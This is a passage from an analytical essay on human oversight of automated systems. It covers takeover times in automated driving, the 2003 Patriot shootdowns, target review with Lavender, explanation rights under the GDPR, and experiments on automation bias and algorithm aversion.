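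That range describes individual drivers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' range describes group averages, which don't show how long the slowest people took. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the whole range. If a car allows only the average time, every driver who is slower than average gets too little. This remains a problem in conditions where the average is longer, because Zhang and colleagues found that times in those conditions also tend to vary more.

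Nearly all these numbers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), notes that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

### Why hands on the wheel are not yet control

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or about 36 metres per second, when an alarm sounds. An obstacle is 360 metres ahead, the distance the car covers in ten seconds. The driver takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds, close to the average in the meta-analysis, and the car has by then travelled about 98 metres. But suppose the driver needs until the eighth second to realise that the obstacle is stationary and in their own lane. Only about 70 metres remain. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, requires

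*v*² / 2*a* = 36.1² / (2 × 7) ≈ 93 metres

so a driver who only brakes hits the obstacle at just over 60 km/h. A car under Regulation 157 should brake by itself before then. Still, a researcher who timed only the hands would have recorded an ordinary takeover.

The eight seconds in this example are an assumption. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a quick response is also a good one. The study put 57 drivers in a simulator on a two-lane motorway. While the car drove itself at up to 100 km/h, they did a memory task, pressing a button when a blue box appeared in a particular position or returned to one it had occupied one or two steps earlier. Seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash ahead, it beeped three times and displayed a text alert. The driver had to take over, change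 lanes to get past the crash, and hand control back. Each driver did this nine times, with different memory tasks and amounts of traffic, and 466 of the takeovers were usable.

Liang and colleagues then tested what helped predict each driver's performance. Drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, especially in their reflexive reactions. Takeover quality, measured by the car's path and the drivers' own ratings, depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A driver may therefore respond quickly but have too little attention left to change lanes well.

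The experiment was probably easier than real driving in one respect, because the alarm came only 30 to 60 seconds into each session and by the ninth session the drivers knew it was coming. Someone two hours into a motorway journey would have had far more time to lose track of the road.

A much smaller experiment distinguished more clearly between taking over quickly and taking over safely. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, 15 people used a surgical robot's controls to drive a simulated car through four emergency handovers. Their takeover times didn't fall significantly from one handover to the next, but they had fewer collisions, and their scores for situation awareness tended to rise. Takeover time did not correlate with the number of collisions, while awareness did to some extent, mainly in the last two handovers. The experiment was too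 small, and its steering device too unusual, to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with what Liang and colleagues found.

The best recent evidence from real roads concerns level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to be watching already. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. They excluded those in which the driver took over to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and kept 6,206 in which the driver stayed in the lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of these takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver's first input came while the system was still active.

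Wang and Zhou measured safety by the time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. In 2,031 cases, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

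The figures show that the most dangerous moment often comes after the driver has legally and physically taken over. They don't prove that the handover made driving more dangerous, because the gap was already shrinking and would have kept shrinking until someone braked hard enough. Wang and Zhou also relied partly on recordings contributed by users of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, who may be more interested in the technology than most drivers.

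### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes the system's two modes. Operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, when the Patriot fires unless someone stops it.

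#### The Tornado

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without the airmen knowing. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

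The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery crew "had about one minute to decide whether to engage". A minute is much longer than most drivers need to take the wheel. The crew noticed the object at once but had difficulty finding out what it was. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The crew also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

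The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which meant giving up much of the minute they had. According to the British inquiry, if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew would only have had to wait for the radar to supply the missing information. But waiting is very hard to recommend to people who believe a missile is about to hit them. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent.

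#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to give themselves more time. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, which Hawley attributes to radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready had the same effect as an order to fire. The Patriot's interceptor found no ballistic missile and instead destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

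The standby procedure had created time for a decision, but the director unknowingly ended that time. A longer pause before the order might not have helped, because the director had misunderstood, or forgotten, what the order would do. An army board still recommended a reprimand because it judged there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted. Central Command's investigation attributed the error to more people. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all misread the jet. Several people had checked, but they shared much of the same bad information.

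#### Whether a slower default would have been better

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". It judged that the design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the 2003 Iraq war. In thirty days, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require new software, displays and training. An army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had already recommended manual operation.

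The ratio of aircraft to missiles is a good reason to make the system hold fire by default, but not a decisive one, because one ballistic missile that gets through can kill many more people than one mistaken shot. The Arms Control Association reports that crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage one type of short-range Iraqi rocket. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every Patriot shot. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for this to work, and that the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. If Iraq had fired more missiles, the extra human check would have protected aircraft but left troops exposed.

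Other crews have had even less time. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the Iranian battery that shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, killing 176 people. Its short-range radar left the operator about ten seconds to interpret the data. The operator tried to get authorisation from higher up, couldn't get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and fired anyway. A rule requiring authorisation would have helped only if it also required operators to hold fire when they lost contact.

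Newer equipment hasn't ended such mistakes. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy jet after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group got its first strong sign of trouble when its lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and someone under fire then radioed for the shooting to stop.

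### Twenty seconds per target

Air-defence crews have little time because a missile may be on its way. Officers who approve targets for a planned air strike usually have longer, though a target may move. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that he said the Israeli army had used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) cites a source who said that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" and that, early in the war, they would spend about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. They didn't have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen that person.

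One officer said he approved dozens of targets a day this way, according to Common Dreams. Three dozen approvals at twenty seconds each take twelve minutes. If that was the pace, the army could have allowed several times as long for each target without filling an officer's working day. Twenty seconds may well have been enough for the check that the officers described, but it was far too short to establish whether someone belonged to an armed group. More time would not have helped much if the screen didn't show the underlying intelligence.

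The Israeli military disputes this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The two accounts conflict less on the length of a review than they appear to, because the military described what analysts are supposed to do and the sources described what they did. An officer could spend twenty seconds on a target under a directive that requires an independent examination but sets no procedure for it.

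*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems. A log of how long each file was open and which documents the officer consulted would settle much of the dispute.

### Minutes per case

A reviewer of dismissals rarely has an alarm to answer. The time available depends on how many cases the employer sends and how many people it hires:

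minutes per case = (reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing) ÷ cases

In a made-up example, a delivery platform's software proposes deactivating 400 couriers a day, and ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on these cases. That allows nine minutes per case. Suppose a proper review takes 25 minutes: five to read the software's grounds and the courier's record, ten to contact the courier and consider the answer, five to check outside facts such as a closed road, and five to write reasons. The ten reviewers could then finish only 144 cases a day and would fall behind by 256. The platform would need 28 reviewers to keep up.

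The average can also understate the time available for harder cases. If 360 of the 400 cases were simple enough to settle in four minutes, the reviewers would have 54 minutes for each of the other 40. But someone has to decide which cases are simple, and if the software makes that decision, its worst mistakes may end up among the four-minute cases, where a reviewer is least likely to find them.

Courts and inspectors could check whether human reviewers have enough time by calculating the average time available for each case. Uber told the Amsterdam court that its protocols required reviewers to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. If the judges had known the number of cases, reviewers and working hours, they could have estimated whether reviewers had time to follow those protocols.

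A reviewer could easily get around a minimum time per file by leaving the file open while doing something else. The minimum would also be arbitrary unless the rule first listed the steps of the review. Ten minutes is plenty to check that a name matches an account, but it may not be enough to reach a courier who is out on a delivery.

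## What must the person in charge understand about the system?

The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in April 2003 had misunderstood or forgotten what the order would do, and might well have given the same order with another minute to think. Overseers need some understanding of the system as well as time to act. The rules differ on whether they must understand how the system works inside, what it can and cannot do, or what effects it will have in a particular setting.

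| What to understand | Commander | Driver | Reviewer of dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works inside | How does the seeker recognise a tank? | How does the software find the lane lines? | Which data go into the score, and how much does each count? |
| What it can and cannot do | Does it confuse tanks with tractors? | Will it brake for a stationary lorry? | When is the score often wrong? |
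| Its effects in this setting | Who is in this valley this afternoon? | What will the car do at these roadworks? | What happens to this courier if the score is wrong? |

A person can know one of these things without the others. A commander may know the farming village in the seeker's path well but not know that the seeker mistakes tractors for tanks. An engineer who knows how the seeker recognises a tank may not know the village is there.

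Military rules put most weight on understanding a weapon's effects. The UN consensus report of September 2026 requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and the American directive adds detailed training and testing duties. *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement to the UN experts, calls an adequate understanding of effects in the context of use a key component of meaningful human control, and says this understanding depends on the weapon being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. This is a good argument for keeping those four terms, which the final report dropped, because nobody can anticipate a weapon's effects without knowing how it tends to behave.

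Driving rules focus on the system's limits and its *mode*, meaning whether it is currently steering, only holding the speed, or doing nothing. No regulation requires a driver to know how the software finds a lane line.

Workplace rules require reasons for individual decisions. If software proposes dismissing a courier, the reviewer has to know which facts about the courier led to that proposal, and the courier may have a right to know them too. They can know this by understanding a small part of how the system works, without following the whole calculation.

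### Feeling safe in a Tesla

Under the tracking condition for meaningful human control, a car must, among other things, do what its driver wants. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) investigated whether drivers feel safe when it does. They used 99 of the 103 transcripts from earlier interviews with people who drove Teslas with "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a test version of the level 2 system. A program searched the transcripts for words about driving, such as "brake", followed closely by words about safety or trust. The researchers then judged from each passage whether the car had followed the driver's reasons.

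Drivers mentioned feeling unsafe 37 times, and in every case the car had not done what they wanted. They mentioned feeling safe 54 times, but in 13 of those cases the car had not done what they wanted either. These 13 included 7 of the 26 mentions of braking and 4 of the 13 mentions of changing lanes.

The drivers in these 13 cases had quite different reasons for feeling safe. One knew about a specific weakness, sudden braking, and kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override the car. Another said the car had moved into lanes that didn't look faster but turned out to be, so often that "it can't be coincidence". That driver had concluded from these successes that the car's choices were better than their own, which is a reason not to intervene the next time the car does something odd.

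The counts are less reliable than they look. A driver who felt unsafe would naturally describe what the car had done wrong, so the perfect match in the unsafe cases isn't surprising. In one lane change counted as failing to follow the driver's reasons, the car kept its indicator on for longer than human drivers do, and the driver liked it. The drivers had also chosen to test the software. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) add in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* that the interview questions were not designed to measure meaningful human control.

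Drivers can also misread what the car shows them. *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, describes a study in which 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. Half of them first had a brief introduction to the icons on the display. Almost everyone could tell when the car had adjusted its speed. Most had trouble, with or without the introduction, when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because it was out of range. Most of the volunteers who hadn't had the introduction also struggled to tell when the steering assistance was inactive. Many of those who had could tell, but often couldn't explain why it was inactive.

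### What's in "Autopilot"

Many drivers hear a system's name long before they see its display. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers. Each driver answered questions about two of five level 2 systems, chosen at random, knowing only their names. According to IIHS, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be fine while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the others.

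People were assigned the names at random, so the names probably caused the difference. But some people must have heard of Tesla's Autopilot in the news, so the figures reflect the product's reputation as well as the word.

British results from March 2025 are similar. In *What Does It Mean?*, a report by the polling firm Ipsos for the Department for Transport, Moss, Behailu and Jordan (2026) asked 2,186 people aged 16 to 75 whether the person in the driver's seat may take their hands off the wheel.

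| Name | Wrongly thought hands may leave the wheel | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 35% | 30% |
| Full Self-Driving | 32% | 29% |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 22% | 29% |
| Co-pilot | 22% | 31% |

The word "Supervised" seems to help here. On a more general question, about how much attention the driver must pay, 44% of people were wrong with or without it. Moss and colleagues take this as a sign that the word doesn't necessarily make things clearer. But with the word, the share who thought the car needed no attention at all fell from 12% to 4%, while more people thought the driver only had to be ready to take over in some situations. That is roughly the duty of a level 3 driver, so the word moved some people to a less dangerous mistake.

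People who had driven a car with at least one assistance feature were more likely to think, wrongly, that they could take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on (43%, against 29% of those who had not). Of those who said they knew a great deal about self-driving cars, 55% were wrong. The survey can't show that using the features causes the mistake, since users were also more often young and male, and young people and men were more often wrong in general. But it does give reason to doubt that using the product will correct the false impression a misleading name gives.

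People can also underestimate a system. 42% of respondents said that an "Automated Lane Keeping System", the level 3 technology that Regulation 157 covers, needs the driver's full attention. This mistake is safer than overestimating the system, but a driver who makes it loses the technology's main benefit.

#### The same car under two names

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes an American experiment that measured what drivers did, not just their opinions. Researchers trained 90 people who had never driven a level 2 car on the same system, Cadillac's Super Cruise. Half learned about it as "AutonoDrive", from material that emphasised convenience and what the system could do. The other half learned about it as "DriveAssist", from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both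 versions were accurate and included all important safety information.

The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road, although the training materials explicitly stated it would not. All the participants then drove about 31 miles on a motorway. The AutonoDrive group spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. They were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system disengaged unexpectedly. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

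The researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. The combined effect may matter more to regulators. Regulation 171 forbids misleading descriptions, but this experiment suggests that a manufacturer could publish accurate material and still leave drivers overconfident.

#### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided on 16 December 2025 that Tesla had broken state law by marketing its driver assistance as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department's announcement, traces the case to advertising that began in May 2021. Tesla had written that the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not do this then or at the time of the decision.

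An administrative law judge who heard the case over five days in July wrote that the name Autopilot followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

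The DMV announced on 17 February, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and kept both licences. But Tesla is challenging the decision in court. Its lawyers said in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser and had not proved its case about consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*.

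The surveys support the DMV's claim that the name misleads people in general. They are weaker evidence about people who bought a Tesla, because buyers saw a manual and warnings that the respondents did not. Tesla's position on "self-driving" is harder to defend. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (Smith, 2025) documents a broad consensus, which includes Tesla, that the term correctly refers only to systems whose users don't need to pay attention.

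### What a company must explain about a decision

A driver needs to know what a car will do next, while a worker who has lost an account needs to know why. In the main European ruling on explaining automated decisions, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, because an automated credit assessment had found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which can't have been the result that led to the refusal.

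CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not given her enough, but the agency sent nothing more. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor had received, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. According to the expert, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the calculation.

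The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either. The company must explain the system even if it is complicated, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used, and how. For a score like CK's, the court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

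The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The same right applies to workers when software alone decides, or when others rely heavily on its score, as in the SCHUFA case. Suppose a delivery platform tells a courier that the software would have kept the account open if it had recorded two detours that week instead of six. The courier can reply that the police had closed a bridge. The full formula would be much less useful to a courier who wants to contest a fact.

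A weakness of this kind of explanation is that many changes might have saved the account, and the company chooses which one to mention. It could describe the detours and omit that a different postcode would also have saved the account. The court's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" should rule this out, but a courier can't easily discover the omission. A regulator who can run the software with altered data could do so much more easily.

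### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

The court assumed that people who understand the reasons for a decision are better able to challenge it. Laws that require reviewers to understand a system's output rest on a similar assumption. The experimental evidence supports these assumptions less than one might expect.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's estimate, while others also saw how the model calculated it from features such as the number of bathrooms. People who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting its output. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information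 to take in.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people an AI assistant about as accurate as they were, for tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. The assistant improved people's results. Adding explanations of its answers didn't improve the results further, and made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made the answer easy to check. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results suggest that people decide, at least partly, whether checking is worth the effort.

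All three experiments used low-stakes tasks and older or simulated AI, so they may not predict how a trained reviewer would behave with a current system. Still, the last result fits the courier's case well. The courier can check the claim about six detours from memory in a few seconds. A reviewer in another country finds the same claim plausible and has no quick way to check it. The same explanation could therefore help the courier contest the decision and make the reviewer more likely to confirm it. Explanations that AI models write about themselves also may not describe how the model reached its answer.

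### Is it enough to know when not to trust it?

If explanations often fail to help, perhaps overseers should learn a simpler, *functional* understanding, which means knowing when a system is reliable and when it isn't, without knowing why. The Tesla driver with a foot on the accelerator had some of this understanding, and so did the IIHS volunteers who learned to recognise that the steering assistance was off. They could not explain why it was off, but they did not need to know that to steer.

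The case for functional understanding is strongest where time is short. In a made-up example, software proposes deactivating 1,000 couriers, and 40 of the proposals are wrong. The phones of 100 of these couriers had lost their GPS signal, and 30 of the 40 mistakes are in this group. A reviewer who knows only that the software is unreliable without a signal can find three quarters of the mistakes by properly investigating those 100 files, a tenth of the total. Knowing the software's formula would add little, and the experiments on explanations suggest it might even distract the reviewer.

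Functional understanding is also easier to test. An employer can give reviewers a set of files with known mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they question, and a carmaker can run a similar test in a simulator. Nobody has an equally good way to measure whether a person understands a neural network.

The main objection is that functional understanding comes from experience and testing, so it can fail in conditions that nobody tested. Suppose the couriers switch to faster electric bikes, and the software wrongly flags them for using cars, which is against the rules, because of their speed. Their GPS signals are fine, so the reviewer trusts the software and confirms a series of wrongful dismissals. Someone who knew that speed counted heavily towards the score could have predicted the problem before the first dismissal. Similarly, one image classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind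 them. A user who had only seen it label wolves in snow and huskies on bare ground would have had no reason to distrust it with a husky in snow.

Stop Killer Robots made a version of this objection about weapons, telling the UN experts that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, but that nobody can reliably test more complex systems this way. The claim about complex systems is probably too strong, since a simulation can reveal many of their faults even if it can't show that none remain. But a commander's knowledge of when to distrust a weapon is limited by the range of conditions the testers thought to include.

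One answer is to divide the work. Engineers and testers study the system's inner workings and look for conditions in which it could fail, and the overseer gets a short list of limits. Rules can then restrict the system to tested conditions, as an operational design domain does for a car. Reviewers could also get the two or three facts that counted most in each case. For example, a reviewer who kept seeing "speed" listed first might start asking couriers what they were riding.

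A system can still fail without warning inside the tested conditions. George and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator in which the car steered itself past slower traffic and, once in every automated drive, headed for a motorcyclist as though it hadn't detected one. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might falsely detect objects and that they would have to intervene when it behaved unsafely. This functional knowledge was accurate, but the drivers couldn't use it to predict which motorcyclist the car would miss. They had to watch the road and compare the car's behavior with what they saw, a comparison that a reviewer can't make if they see only the software's own data.

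## Do people use the power to overrule the machine?

An overseer who has the power to overrule a system can still use it badly in two ways, by accepting an output that is wrong or by overruling one that is right. Each mistake has its own rate:

- miss rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- false-overrule rate = right outputs overruled ÷ all right outputs

An employer can't tell whether a reviewer helps without knowing both how often the reviewer overrules right outputs and how often they miss wrong ones. A reviewer can bring the first rate to zero by approving everything, or the second by rejecting everything.

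Suppose again that a delivery platform's software proposes deactivating 1,000 couriers, 40 of them wrongly. A reviewer rejects 40 of the proposals, but only 20 of those were wrong. The other 20 wrong proposals go through, and 20 couriers who did break the rules keep their accounts. The platform still makes 40 wrong decisions, as many as it would without a reviewer. The reviewer misses 50% of the wrong proposals and rejects only about 2% of the right ones, but right proposals outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. A reviewer therefore reduces the number of mistakes only if they are more than 24 times as likely to reject a wrong proposal as a right one. That threshold rises as the software gets more accurate.

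This count treats both mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly losing an account is worse than wrongly keeping one, the reviewer did some good by replacing 20 mistakes of the first kind with 20 of the second. In air defence the two mistakes are harder to weigh against each other, because one may kill a friendly crew and the other may let a missile through.

Automation bias raises the miss rate. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, raises the false-overrule rate, because people reject a machine's output even when they have good reason to rely on it.

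### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice when deciding whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds per round. In most rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

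Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated probability of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge become overconfident.

The curve shows how much people relied on advice, not how often they were wrong to do so. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. It is quite sensible for someone who is almost guessing to take the advice of an extensively tested system.

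A follow-up came closer to measuring the two error rates. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could work out the right answer from the picture.

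| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after right advice, as a share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not. The public changed their answers almost equally often either way (11.7% and 11.4%).

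Kahn and colleagues treat the last row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful. About half the advice was right, so the row's 45% of all rounds means that people kept their first answer roughly nine times in ten when the advice was right. With a rate that high, the row probably includes many cases where people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

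The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment can't prove it. They took the survey three years after the public did, and they got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with the public's 52%. The gap in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

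### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

A wrong answer is easy to identify in these experiments because an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, but in hiring, each decision can look reasonable even when the pattern is discriminatory. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 528 people online in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men. Four of the men had similarly good qualifications; two of these were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard rounds in which someone wasn't paying attention.

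Participants first chose without help. They then did three rounds with recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. For high-status jobs, their choices followed the recommendations closely:

| Simulated AI | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated probability that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
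| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them. When the recommendations were severely biased against white candidates, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs than when they chose without AI.

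The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI never meant choosing someone worse. Participants also had little reason to be suspicious, because Wilson and colleagues told them the research was about efficiency and whether AI agreed with people. The results therefore show that a reviewer can approve a series of shortlists that are each defensible but together discriminatory, not that people would reject an obviously better candidate on a machine's advice.

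Professionals who knew about the bias did not do much better in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 Italians and Germans added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could return borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, among other characteristics, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. A "fair" model left out both gender and nationality.

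The researchers then showed 12 pairs of these people to 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in the two countries and asked them to choose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. Everyone with a model could see how it weighted each characteristic, and the researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well a candidate they had chosen performed.

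The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans, while with the discriminatory model they discriminated against women.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either model very closely. Even when one candidate's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. They were exercising a great deal of independent judgment, but it didn't remove the model's bias, which an auditor who saw only this figure might miss. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, because most participants would have earned more by following either model, so resisting the discriminatory one could cost them money.

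The two hiring experiments differ too much to give a general rate at which people follow AI. In the American experiment, the candidates were nearly tied, so a recommendation could easily settle the choice. The European professionals had six characteristics to weigh and had stated their own preferences beforehand. But both experiments suggest that the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight, because an override helps only if the output was wrong.

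### A veto through the steering wheel

A driver can correct an automated car without rejecting everything it does. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and automation, using 24 drivers in a simulator where the car repeatedly headed for a motorcyclist.

In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the car apply force to the wheel together. The driver can feel which way the car is steering and push back. In *traded control*, the car steers until the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force, which gives the driver full control. The car starts to take the steering back about a second after the driver stops applying that force. Each driver did four trials with each arrangement, in random order.

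Drivers reacted faster to the car's mistake when they shared the steering, by a large margin of 1.33 standard deviations. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their peak force on the wheel was lower.

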